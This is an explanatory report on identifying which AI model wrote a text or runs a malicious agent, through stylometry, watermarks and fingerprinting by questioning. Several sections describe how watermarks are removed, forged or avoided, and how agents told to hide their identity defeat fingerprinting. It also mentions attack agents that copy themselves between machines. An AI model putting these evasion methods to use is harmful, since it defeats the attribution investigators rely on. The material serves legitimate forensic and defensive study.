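| Translation | 91.8% | 96.7% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 53.1% |
| Summary | 58.1% | not tested |
| Rewriting in another style | not tested | 29.0% |

The translation tests differ because Sun and colleagues left the text in Chinese, while the other study translated it back. The gap for paraphrase probably comes mostly from training. Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on text that GPT-4o mini had paraphrased, so it could learn which features of each model's style remained after that paraphrasing. An investigator would seldom know which rewriter the attacker had used, so the lower figures are a better guide to results on unexpected rewrites.

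Accuracy was still 58% on one-paragraph summaries, where GPT-4o mini chose nearly all the words, so models differ in what they say as well as how they say it. Accuracy after a change of style was 29%, about twice the 14% expected from guessing among seven models.

Rewriting a text weakens the evidence that a machine was involved less than the evidence of which model wrote it, presumably because the rewriter is also a machine. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* found that rewritten passages could lose most of the signs of their source and still be distinguishable from the human texts used for comparison. That result depends on one particular set of human texts, and other studies found larger losses. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) put human and machine research ideas through several rounds of paraphrase and found that the signs of machine authorship gradually faded. For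 code, Bisztray and colleagues cite the CodeMirage benchmark, in which the F1 score for telling machine-written programs from human ones fell from 0.95 to 0.65 after a different model paraphrased them.

### How much a positive result proves

Suppose investigators have a test for one suspect model. It gives a positive result for 95% of the texts that model wrote and 5% of all other texts. They run it on 10,000 phishing messages, 100 of which the suspect model wrote.

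The model wrote 100 of the messages, and the test correctly flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Of the 590 positive results, only 95 are right, or about 16%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

P(suspect model | positive) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

The test is still useful because it raised the probability from 1% to 16%, but that is far below the 95% chance of having found the right model that "95% accurate" might suggest. A positive result would be right 95% of the time if the suspect model had written half of the messages. If it had written one in 100 but the false positive rate were 0.1%, a positive result would be right about 91% of the time.

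An investigator can get much more from stylometry when other evidence has already narrowed the list of candidate models. If the attacker's files show that the harness could call only two models, a test that is 95% accurate may nearly settle which of them wrote a message. The same test would mostly produce false leads if it were run on every suspicious email a company receives.

More messages from the same attacker can also help. Each positive result multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, one positive result gives a probability of 16%, two give 78% and three give almost 99%.

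That calculation holds only if the errors are independent, and with related models they are not. If Kimi K3 had written 100 messages, the detectors that Desai and colleagues tested would probably have attributed around 90 of them to Claude, giving the investigator seemingly overwhelming evidence for the wrong model.

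## Watermarks in model output

Related models can write alike, but a developer can create more specific evidence of which model wrote a text by adding a watermark, a statistical signal in the model's choice of words. Readers don't notice the signal, but anyone with the right key can test for it and calculate how often ordinary text would give the same result by chance.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to watermark at least some of the text their services generate. A long phishing message written with one of these services may therefore contain good evidence of its source. An intruder's commands will rarely contain enough of the watermark to detect, and an attacker who runs a model privately can leave the watermark out.

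### How a green-list watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple scheme on which much later work builds. It doesn't change the model. It changes how the software around the model picks each token:

1. The software turns the previous token into a number that looks random but is always the same for that token.
2. It uses this number to divide the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
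3. It adds a constant, δ, to the model's score for every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token from them.

With a δ of 2, each green token becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to the red ones. If a model gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50% chance each and only "grey" is green, the watermark raises the probability of "grey" to 88%. But if the model is 99% sure that "Obama" follows "Barack" and "Obama" is red, its probability falls only to 93%, even if every alternative is green. The watermark therefore has much less effect where the model is nearly certain of the next token.

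To detect the watermark, an investigator needs the text and the rule for making the lists, but not the model. The detector recreates the green list for each token, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens tested, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. In text without the watermark, about γT tokens would be green by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so z measures how many standard deviations G is above the number expected by chance.

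Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and 130 of the tokens are green. About 100 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Unwatermarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 cases.

If rewriting the text halves the excess of green tokens, 115 tokens are green and z is about 2.1. Chance alone would produce that in about 1.7% of texts. With the weakened signal, the investigator would need about 800 tokens, four times as many, to get back to 4.2, because z grows with the square root of the length.

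### False positives

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which gives a false positive rate of about three in 100,000. They tested it on about 500 texts of 200 tokens each, which a small model wrote as continuations of news articles. The detector found the watermark in 98.4% of them. In most of the texts it missed, few words were likely to come next at each point, as in passages the model had memorised.

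That false positive rate is much lower than those of the style classifiers. In the earlier example of 10,000 phishing messages, of which a suspect model wrote 100, the style test wrongly flagged 495 of the others. A watermark test with a threshold of 4 would wrongly flag 0.3 of them on average. If the investigator lowered the threshold to 2 to catch rewritten messages, the test would wrongly flag about 225.

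The formula assumes that each token is an independent trial. If a text repeats a phrase that happens to be green, the detector counts the same coincidence many times, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting a repeated phrase once. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found in large experiments that when the intended false positive rate was very low, the thresholds then in use produced far more false positives than the theory predicted, and it proposed corrected tests.

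Checking such low false positive rates takes a large amount of text. *TextSeal* (2026), which describes a watermark from Meta, uses a million Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. At a rate of three in 100,000, that many passages would produce only about 30 false positives.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

The green-list scheme makes some words more likely than the model intended, which can reduce the quality of the text. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe, can avoid this by picking each token through a knockout tournament:

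1. The software combines the previous four tokens with a secret key to produce a seed, a starting number for what follows.
2. From the seed, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. It draws candidates at random according to the model's own probabilities. Three rounds need eight candidates, and the same token may appear more than once.
4. It pairs the candidates. In each pair, the one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a tie is settled at random.
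5. The last remaining candidate becomes the next token.

Suppose there is one round and the model rates two words equally likely. Half the time, the software draws the same word twice, and that word has a 50% chance of scoring 1. The other half of the time, it draws both words, and the winner has a 75% chance of scoring 1 because it scores 0 only if both words do. Overall, the chosen word has a 62.5% chance of scoring 1, compared with 50% in unwatermarked text. If the model is certain of the next word, both candidates are the same and the chance stays at 50%.

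With two candidates in each match, the watermark doesn't change any word's chance of being chosen, averaged over all possible seeds. Dathathri and colleagues found no loss of quality in a live test on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini.

To check a text, the detector recreates the scores and takes their average:

Score = (1/mT) Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> g<sub>ℓ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, r<sub>t</sub>)

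Here T is the number of tokens, m is the number of rounds, x<sub>t</sub> is token t, r<sub>t</sub> is its seed, and g<sub>ℓ</sub> is the score that token receives in round ℓ. The mean score is about 0.5 for unwatermarked text and higher for watermarked text. Each extra round adds evidence, but less than the one before. The researchers generally used 30 rounds.

Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to have less randomness in their choice of each word. This leaves fewer word choices that a watermark can influence, so an investigator may need longer texts from these models to detect it.

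### Which services add watermarks

| Developer | Method | Text that carries the watermark | Who can test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini apps and programming interface (API) | No public detector for text |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, being introduced from October 2026; API only if the customer turns it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

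Google has watermarked text in its Gemini apps since 2024, but its documents are less clear about the API, through which other programs use the model. In the Google developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a representative first said that API text had no watermark, then corrected this to say it did. According to a later reply, no public tool could check such text. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists only images, video and audio as files its public detector accepts.

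Anthropic gives the most detail. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covers text from supported models, including all the recent ones, in its own products, through its API and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the user changes the settings that control token selection. An attacker using the API could do this deliberately.

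OpenAI's textGrain combines the random word groups of the green-list scheme with a method that preserves the model's own probabilities. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that this design makes the watermark harder to detect. According to Infostart's *Egy korszak lezárul* (2026), the watermark is off by default in OpenAI's API, so an attacker who builds an agent on the API can avoid it by keeping the default setting.

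A positive result usually points to a developer, not to a model version or a user. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the watermark contains nothing about the person, organisation or conversation, and that the company's key cannot detect another developer's watermark. Infostart reports that OpenAI's watermark doesn't identify the user either. The result is still useful because investigators learn which company to ask for records, and those records may lead to an account.

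A developer could give every customer a different key, but testing a text against more keys makes a false match more likely. If each test has a false positive rate of three in 100,000, testing against 1,000 keys gives a false match about 3% of the time. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proves that some schemes cannot avoid such errors and proposes separate signals for detecting a watermark and identifying the user.

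### Commands, code and private copies

Most of an intruder's output is hard to watermark because the task leaves little choice of wording. A model that has to list the files in a folder will probably write `ls`, whatever the watermark key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard programming loop whose first few tokens largely determine the rest. Changing those tokens to strengthen the watermark could break the program.

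Suppose a watermark produces the earlier example's 15-point excess of green tokens in ordinary prose, but only a 1.5-point excess in a command log. The investigator would need 100 times as much text to reach the same z-score, about 20,000 tokens instead of 200. Few logs of a single agent's commands would be that long, and many of the commands would be repeats, which the detector should count only once.

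Logs also contain only pieces of the model's text. With SynthID-Text's usual settings, the detector needs the four tokens before each token it checks. The text just before a command may be something the model wrote to itself or to its harness, which the victim never sees. A short command might therefore contain no tokens that the detector can check.

Code comments can be worded more freely than the code itself, and Anthropic says they can carry the watermark, but compiling the malware removes them. If they are long enough, documents that an agent writes to get past a decoy service should carry the watermark better than its commands do.

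Even with suitable text, a victim usually can't run the test. Anthropic limits its detector to eligible organisations, including regulators, law enforcement and independent researchers, and OpenAI restricts access similarly. An investigator who doesn't suspect a particular model would have to ask each developer separately. Developers have a reason to limit access, since an attacker with a detector could keep editing a message until the detector no longer found the watermark.

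The biggest gap is private use, because whoever runs an open-weight model also controls the software that picks its tokens. Google has published SynthID-Text's code so that developers can apply it to their own models, but an attacker has no reason to do so. Likewise, if a developer added the watermark only when picking tokens, a thief who copied the model's weights and ran them on ordinary software would get text without it.

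### Watermarks trained into the weights

A developer can try to close this gap by changing the weights so that the model generates watermarked text on ordinary software. The developer can train the model to imitate its own watermarked output from a scheme such as the green list. GaussMark adds a pattern of small random changes to the weights and later tests whether a text reflects them. *OpenStamp* (2026) builds the watermark into the model's last layer, which converts its internal calculations into a score for each token.

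The developer has to add the watermark before publishing the model, because it can't change copies that people have already downloaded. Attackers can then weaken the watermark by fine-tuning the model, even if they don't know the watermark exists.

*MarkTune* (2025) measured how much of a watermark's signal survives when the model is fine-tuned on ordinary web text using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. With the detector set to a 1% false positive rate, MarkTune's own watermark was still detectable in a substantial share of texts after 1,500 training steps, unlike those of GaussMark and a version of the green-list scheme trained into the weights. MarkTune's signal lasted longer because it was stronger at the start and faded no faster than the other two. Further training might well remove it too.

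A 1% false positive rate is also much higher than the original green-list test's rate of three in 100,000. Among the 9,900 phishing messages the suspect model didn't write, a 1% rate would produce about 99 false matches, roughly the number of messages the model did write.

Attackers can also merge a model with another by combining their weights. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that earlier work on durability had not directly tried to make watermarks survive merging. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (2026) considers weight changes more generally and calculates limits on how much they can alter the evidence from OpenStamp. Such limits could cover changes that nobody has tested.

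### A watermark that appears only in French

In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) judged that general watermarks for open-weight models were not yet ready for use, because they reduced text quality and ordinary fine-tuning often removed them. They therefore trained a watermark into only one kind of output, such as answers in French. This watermark serves as an embedded fingerprint that an owner can use to recognise the model.

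During training, the model learns to imitate its own green-list output on French text and its original, unwatermarked output on everything else. To test a suspect service, the owner asks 1,000 questions in French, limits each answer to 200 tokens, joins the answers and calculates a single z score. The researchers estimate that this costs about $0.20 at GPT-5 prices.

They tested three open-weight models with one, three and eight billion weights. For each kind of change, they ran the detection test five times per model, and it succeeded every time. The changes included:

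- fine-tuning on general questions, on mathematics and on French conversations;
- storing the weights with less precision, or setting half of them to zero;
- paraphrasing the answers, including with a model trained to remove green-list watermarks;
- telling the model to answer in English.

The test never found the fingerprint in the three original models. That is encouraging, but five runs on each of three models can't show that the false positive rate is very low.

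The method is durable largely because it tests so much text. A thousand answers can contain up to 200,000 tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a green share less than half a percentage point above the expected 50% is enough for a z of 4 at that length. Fine-tuning on French conversations and the specialised paraphraser both weakened the signal in each answer, but enough remained across all the answers to detect it.

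A victim rarely has 200,000 tokens to test. The logs of a break-in contain French answers only if the agent had a reason to write in French, and a fraudster's chat agent is unlikely to answer 1,000 questions from one target. The method suits a developer that can query a suspicious service as often as it likes. If the operator learned that French was the chosen language, it could also block French questions, though Gloaguen and colleagues point out that this would make the service less useful.

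### Editing and paraphrase

Rewriting affects a watermark more directly than it affects style, because even a synonym can erase part of the signal. Changing a token also changes the seed for the tokens that follow. If the seed depends on the previous four tokens, a token keeps its signal only if it and those four are unchanged. If 10% of the tokens are changed at random, about 59% of positions keep their signal (0.9<sup>5</sup>), and a z of 4.2 would fall to about 2.5. At 25%, only about 24% keep it, and z would fall to about 1.0.

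OpenAI's own tests of textGrain show a similarly steep decline:

| Watermark | Length in tokens | Change to the text | Watermark found |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Green list | 200 | None | 98.4% |
| textGrain | 400 | None | 92% |
| textGrain | 400 | 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| textGrain | 400 | 25% of words replaced | 17% |
| French fingerprint | Up to 200,000 | Every answer paraphrased | 5 of 5 tests per model |

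The green-list result has a false positive rate of about three in 100,000. Infostart, which reports the textGrain figures, gives no false positive rate, so this table can't be used to rank the two schemes. In another of OpenAI's tests under ideal conditions, the detection rate was about 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400. Outside researchers had difficulty checking textGrain because OpenAI's technical report did not include code. *TextSeal2* (2026) rebuilt the method from the written description and warns that OpenAI's version may differ.

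Editing also makes SynthID-Text's watermark harder to detect. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) tested the watermark against synonym substitution, paraphrasing, rearrangement, and translation into another language and back. Detection became much less accurate even after light paraphrasing or translation. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its own watermark completely, but that replacing every word will.

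Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that an attacker would have to change about a quarter of the tokens in a long text to remove a strict version of their watermark, in which the model never uses red tokens. Making those changes by hand is a lot of work, but another model can make them in seconds. A missing watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a model did not write a message.

### Forged and misleading watermarks

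An attacker may also want one model's text to carry another model's watermark. The easiest way is to have a watermarked service rewrite or translate the text. Suppose a private copy of DeepSeek writes a phishing message and the attacker has Claude translate it. Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the message can carry Anthropic's watermark. The detector correctly identifies text that Claude processed, but an investigator would be wrong to conclude that Claude ran the attack.

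Attackers can also forge a watermark more directly. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes "watermark stealing", in which attackers work out a scheme's hidden pattern from its output, then remove or imitate the watermark. If the green list depends only on the previous token, an attacker with enough watermarked text could count which words follow a given word unusually often, then use those words in text from any model. Making the list depend on more tokens gives the attacker far more patterns to learn, but also makes the watermark easier to damage by editing.

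Distillation could unintentionally mislead investigators. Developers can give a model a watermark by training it to imitate watermarked text, so a company that trains its model on another service's answers might also pick up traces of that service's watermark. Some open-weight models that resemble Claude in style could then resemble it on a watermark test too, although strong traces would require a lot of watermarked training text.

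Gloaguen and colleagues raise a similar problem with ownership claims. Someone could train a fingerprint into a model they didn't make and then claim the model as theirs. They say an owner would normally need other evidence, such as training data and computing records.

The developer's request log can settle many of these doubts. If the log contains the original message and a request to translate it, the watermark came from the translation. If it shows that an agent wrote the message and sent it to the victim, the watermark and the log support each other.

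### Whether every watermark can be removed

There is a general argument that a determined attacker can always remove a watermark. Suppose the attacker has one tool that makes small changes to a text and another that detects whether a change has made the text worse. By repeatedly making changes and keeping the harmless ones, the attacker can eventually produce a text of about the same quality whose words no longer depend on the watermark's key. The attacker doesn't need to know how the watermark works.

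One reply is that both tools have to be very good. An attacker with a private model that can rewrite any message without loss of quality could have used that model to write the message. On this view, watermarks are most useful against people who need the watermarked model because it is better than anything they can run themselves, or who don't bother to rewrite its output.

Another reply is to prove that removing the watermark also lowers the quality of the model's text. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) proves this for a watermark in the model's weights, under stated assumptions about the attacker. The proof is much stronger for very long texts than for ordinary ones. It shows that the chance of missing the watermark is at most e<sup>−ε⁴T</sup>, where ε is the strength of the watermark and T is the number of distinct tokens. With an ε of 0.3, guaranteeing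 a miss rate of 1% or less takes about 570 distinct tokens. Most responses in the paper's experiments had fewer than 100.

The watermark was still detectable in practice, because the formula gives a worst case. For a phishing message of a hundred words, the formula guarantees almost nothing, so the investigator has to rely on measured results.

### What the marking rules require

Several developers introduced text watermarks in 2026 because of Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. According to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, companies that provide text-generating systems must mark the output in a machine-readable way so that it can be detected as AI-generated. The rules took effect on 2 August 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). Systems launched before then have a transition period, and Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* notes an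 exception for very short text.

The rules allow alternatives to watermarks. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) also examines metadata, marks in a text's structure, logs of generated text, and detectors that need no mark. By August, about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

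China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of generated text and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. The hidden label must include the service provider's name or code, which would help an investigator more than a label that reads only "AI-generated". However, the metadata is stored in the file, so it is lost when somebody copies the text into an email. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

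## Questioning a suspect agent

Investigators who rely on style and watermarks can only analyze what an agent happened to write. If they can also send the agent messages and read its replies, they can ask questions that different models answer differently until the answers point to one model.

In the best laboratory tests, this kind of questioning identifies the right model among dozens of candidates more than 90% of the time. Accuracy can be much lower on working agents. It fell below 20% in one test where the agents were instructed to hide their identity and reply in a fixed format.

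### When an agent will answer

A scam chatbot has to reply to its targets, so anyone who receives its messages can question it. The questions have to sound like a real target's, because a person supervising the chatbot may notice strange ones and end the conversation.

If an attacker runs a model on a rented server and leaves the endpoint open to the internet, investigators can send the model any prompt, or connect it to their own harness and give it tasks. They may need legal authority to do so, and the attacker can take the server offline at any time.

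An agent that breaks into servers or copies itself between machines normally doesn't accept messages from its victims. A decoy service can make it fill in required fields, but an investigator can't hold an open-ended conversation with it.

### Eight questions

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024; USENIX Security 2025) presents a tool of the same name, which later studies use for comparison more often than any other. The tool is meant for security testers who want to know which model runs inside a company's chatbot, but an investigator could question a scammer's chatbot in the same way.

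A good question for this purpose gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever its operator's instructions. The researchers collected about 50 questions and searched for the eight that worked best together. The collection included:

- questions about the model itself, such as when its training data ends;
- harmful requests, which models refuse in different words;
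- questions with an ethical or political side, such as "Is climate change real?";
- malformed messages, such as a greeting in several languages.

Models often name the wrong developer, as agents did at the decoy services, but a false answer still helps identify a model that gives it consistently. "Who created you?" was the most reliable identity question.

LLMmap then compares the answers with those of known models:

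1. It sends the eight questions and records the answers.
2. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, converts each question and each answer into 1,024 numbers.
3. A small neural network combines all of these into one vector of 384 numbers.
4. The tool calculates the cosine similarity between this vector and a stored template for each known model, and names the model with the most similar template.

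The researchers trained the network to produce similar vectors for answers that the same model gave under different instructions. They also built a version without templates, which chooses directly from a fixed list of 42 models. That version was right 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% with three, compared with about 2% for guessing.

The version with templates was right 91% of the time. When the researchers left a model out of training and added only its template afterwards, accuracy was 81%. The 81% figure is the most relevant to an investigator, who will often have to add new models without retraining the network.

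The tests varied the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any conversation. Several of the 42 models were closely related, and most of the errors on the hardest one to identify, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, came from confusing it with models fine-tuned from it.

An operator who knows the questions can tamper with the agent's answers. Pasquini and colleagues simulated an operator who replaced every refusal, and every answer that mentioned a model or developer, with another model's answer. This cut identification accuracy by more than half. Asking other kinds of questions restored most of it, so a determined operator would also have to tamper with many ordinary replies.

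### Testing for one suspected model

An investigator who already suspects a particular model can use a narrower test called TRAP. It searches for a string of odd-looking text that makes the suspected model give an answer chosen in advance, while other models answer more or less at random. Wang and colleagues explain that designing the test requires access to the suspected model's weights, but applying it requires only ordinary messages. TRAP's developers reported that it recognised the model over 95% of the time from a single exchange, with a false positive rate below 0.2%.

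Anyone can prepare such a test for an open-weight model, but the developer would normally have to do it for a closed one. The odd text could also warn a scammer who reads the conversation.

### What instructions and tools do to the answers

Most agents that an investigator might question also have tools and long instructions. In *From Lab to Wild* (Siposova, 2026), the security company Lasso tested LLMmap on a customer-service agent, an email assistant and a research assistant, each running 13 models in turn:

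| Set-up | Exact model | Exact model, or at least its family or developer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model alone | 61.5% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary agent with tools | 51.3% | 87.2% |
| Agent that replies only in German | 38.5% | 59.0% |
| Agent told to hide its identity | 17.9% | 48.7% |

Each row covers only 39 attempts, so the difference between the first two could be chance, but the drop to 17.9% is too large for that. The agents in that row also had to use a rigid reply format and call a tool at every turn, so the test doesn't show which instruction contributed most to the drop.

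The tools also added emails, documents and search results to the model's context, and retrieved text like this can change the model's replies. Siposova did not measure this effect separately from the effect of the tools themselves.

LLMmap's wrong answers were also harder to spot with German replies or the hardened instructions, because match scores no longer separated them from right ones. With the model alone or in an ordinary agent, wrong answers tended to match their templates less closely, so an investigator could discard the weakest matches.

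Using another AI agent to ask the questions did not help. The questioning agent named the exact model in 7.7% of attempts on ordinary agents and 2.6% on hardened ones. About 86% of its guesses were Claude or GPT models, although nearly half of the models tested were versions of Llama.

### Newer methods

Later studies try to make questioning work on deployed agents. *AdaptPrint* fits its questions to the agent's job. Wang and colleagues' tool, LIDAR, gives coding agents small programming tasks. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) ask an agent to copy awkward text into a tool.

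| Method | Candidates | Contact with the suspect | Accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| LLMmap | 42 | 8 questions | 95% | Strong instructions from the operator |
| AdaptPrint | 27 | 3 questions, each with a follow-up | 81% | Services that switch between models |
| LIDAR | 24 | 6 coding tasks | 91–99% | Needs a known harness that the investigator controls |
| AgentTrace | 6 | 10 copying tasks | 93% | Software that tidies up the agent's tool calls |

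All four figures apply only when the true model is on the list. The tests used different models and conditions, so readers can't use the table to tell which method is best.

#### Questions that fit the agent's job

Many services block off-topic questions. In AdaptPrint's tests, one such filter rejected 133 of 144 attempts to use LLMmap's questions, but only 3 of 54 attempts to use AdaptPrint's.

AdaptPrint has another model write a question on the agent's subject, such as a product comparison for a shopping assistant. It then compares the agent's answer with the candidates in three ways. Each candidate answers the same question, continues the agent's own answer from partway through, and answers a follow-up question after reading the first exchange. The idea is that a model continues its own text much as it did the first time.

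AdaptPrint scores each pair of answers on both meaning and wording. For wording, it uses the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of short word sequences in the two answers. If each answer has 40 sequences and they share 20, J is 20/60, or 0.33. If one answer has 160 sequences, the other has 40, and they share 30, J is only 30/170, or 0.18, even though they have more sequences in common. For this reason AdaptPrint often failed to recognise Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which tends to write long answers.

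The tests used 12 target models and 18 system prompts, most of them taken from real services. Accuracy was between 56% and 66% with one question, and asking more questions raised it to 81%. The method identified at least eight of the 12 models under every prompt, including two prompts designed for agents that use retrieved text.

In the same tests, LLMmap identified the right model only 36.6% of the time when its reference samples came from a single general prompt. With samples collected under many other prompts and only 12 candidates, its accuracy rose to 57.4% and AdaptPrint's to 87.0%. Investigators who know roughly what instructions a scam agent has could therefore improve their chances of identifying its model by giving the candidate models similar instructions.

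#### Small programming tasks

LIDAR suits an exposed endpoint, because the investigator can connect a coding harness to it and watch what the model does. It sets three tasks, each in two versions:

- The agent corrects a faulty function. In one version, the instructions also require it to run the tests.
- The agent runs the tests and then fixes a fault. In one version, the first test run returns a temporary error that the investigator has planted.
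- The agent changes a function to match a written specification. In one version, a test contradicts the specification.

Models often take different steps to reach the same result. On the first task, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied, Kimi K2.7 reread the edited file before finishing, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests without being told to. LIDAR converts the six runs into 272 measurements and compares them with recorded runs of each candidate model. LLMmap identified only 45% to 57% of the same models in these harnesses.

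Telling the models to hide their identity had little effect on LIDAR's accuracy. In a smaller test with six models, it stayed at 100% in one harness and fell from 97% to 92% in another. But the instructions concerned what the models said about themselves, and Wang and colleagues did not test a model trained to imitate another's working habits.

The method needs 90 recorded runs for each combination of model and harness. It would be of little use against a scam chatbot, because the harness belongs to the scammer and running a scam doesn't require repairing software.

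#### Copying awkward text

AgentTrace uses differences in how models divide text into tokens. The investigator asks the agent to call a tool and copy an exact string into one of the tool's fields. The string might contain an invisible character that some models handle badly. If the model copies the string incorrectly, the tool rejects the call and returns an error, and the model tries again.

Models that divide text the same way often make the same first mistake but correct it differently. After such an error, Llama-3-8B often shortened the string and failed again, while the larger Llama-3-70B more often rewrote the difficult character in a form the tool accepted.

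For each candidate model m, AgentTrace calculates the probability of the whole sequence:

P(sequence | m) = P(e | m) × P(r<sub>1</sub> | e, m) × Π<sub>t≥2</sub> P(r<sub>t</sub> | r<sub>t−1</sub>, e, m)

Here e is the result of the first attempt and r<sub>t</sub> is the model's correction at step t. Suppose models A and B both fail the first attempt 60% of the time. After failing, A shortens the string 70% of the time and B 20%. After shortening it once, A shortens it again 80% of the time and B 50%. The probability of failing and then shortening the string twice is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 for A and 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06 for B, so A is 5.6 times as likely as B to produce this sequence.

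Zhao and colleagues told the substitute models to claim to be GPT-4o. Accuracy was 65% with one copying task, 93% with ten and 96% with 50. Without the corrections, the method could not tell the two Llama models apart, or two Qwen models that also share a tokenizer.

The test included only six models, all old by 2026. It also required the investigator to see the tool calls and the errors. The method could fail if software between the model and the tool removes invisible characters, or if the session ends after the first error.

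### Identifying a model from ordinary conversation

Investigators talking to a scammer's agent usually can't set it programming tasks or ask it to copy strange strings. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) therefore tested whether a few turns of normal conversation would be enough to identify the model.

Researchers used a small Qwen model as a "detective" that talked to agents about 70 topics, mostly in customer support and negotiation. The agents ran six models under 40 system prompts, which gave 240,000 conversations. A simple classifier based on words, runs of characters, punctuation and message length identified the right model 98% of the time. Four of the six models came from OpenAI, so the classifier had to tell apart models from the same developer. It distinguished two of them, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b, with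 95% accuracy.

Guessing among six models would be right only 17% of the time, so the result is strong for models on the list. But the classifier's training and test data came from different parts of the same collection and probably shared topics and system prompts. An unfamiliar scam agent would be harder to identify.

### Linking agents that share instructions

White and colleagues also studied how to tell whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same system prompt. An investigator could use this to connect scam accounts on different websites without knowing their model or system prompt.

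Their best method gives both conversations to one neural network, which scores how likely they are to come from the same agent. They trained it on 15 system prompts and tested it on five others. When two test conversations came from different agents, both agents used the same model, so the network had to detect the effect of their system prompts.

They measured the results by AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen pair from the same agent scores higher than a randomly chosen pair from different agents:

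AUC = P(s<sub>same</sub> > s<sub>different</sub>) + ½ P(s<sub>same</sub> = s<sub>different</sub>)

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three pairs from the same agent score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three pairs from different agents score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Comparing each score in the first group with each score in the second gives nine comparisons. The same-agent pair scores higher in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

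The method's AUC was 0.768 with one conversation per agent, 0.83 with five, and 0.943 with 50. Investigators may be able to hold 50 conversations with a public chatbot, but a scammer is likely to stop replying long before that.

Even an AUC of 0.943 leaves many false links if true ones are rare. With 50 conversations per agent, one threshold correctly matched 76.1% of pairs that were the same agent and wrongly matched 7.3% of pairs that were different agents. If only ten of 1,000 pairs of scam agents were the same, this threshold would match about eight of them and wrongly match about 72 other pairs. Investigators would need payment records or other evidence to tell which of the 80 matches were correct.

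Even if two agents do share the same instructions, different gangs may be running them, because both gangs may have bought the same scam kit. One gang may also use several sets of instructions.

#### Rewritten replies and real chatbots

Having GPT-4o mini rewrite every reply reduced the AUC by 0.10 in a separate test with one target model. With ten conversations per agent, the AUC was still 0.94. Shorter conversations lowered the AUC more, to 0.87 with three turns and 0.69 with only the first turn.

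The method also worked on five airlines' customer-service assistants. After the researchers removed the airlines' names, disguised the flight details and left out the first turn, the AUC was 0.867 with one conversation per assistant and 0.927 with 50. Differences between the airlines' policies may have helped.

The test closest to a criminal investigation used conversations between suspected scammers and a simulated victim on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. The AUC was 0.96, but many accounts had repeated the same scripted messages. Without those messages, the AUC fell to 0.81, though the paper's list of findings gives this figure as 0.87. The labels showed only which conversations came from the same account. Some of the scammers may therefore have been people, and nobody could check which models the others used.

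### When the model changes without notice

An operator can replace a model or rewrite its instructions between conversations. White and colleagues suggest comparing conversations from different dates to detect such changes, though they tested agents with different prompts, not real updates. A threshold suited to linking scammers would produce many false alarms here. The threshold they used found 76.1% of true matches, so it would wrongly flag about 24% of unchanged agents as changed.

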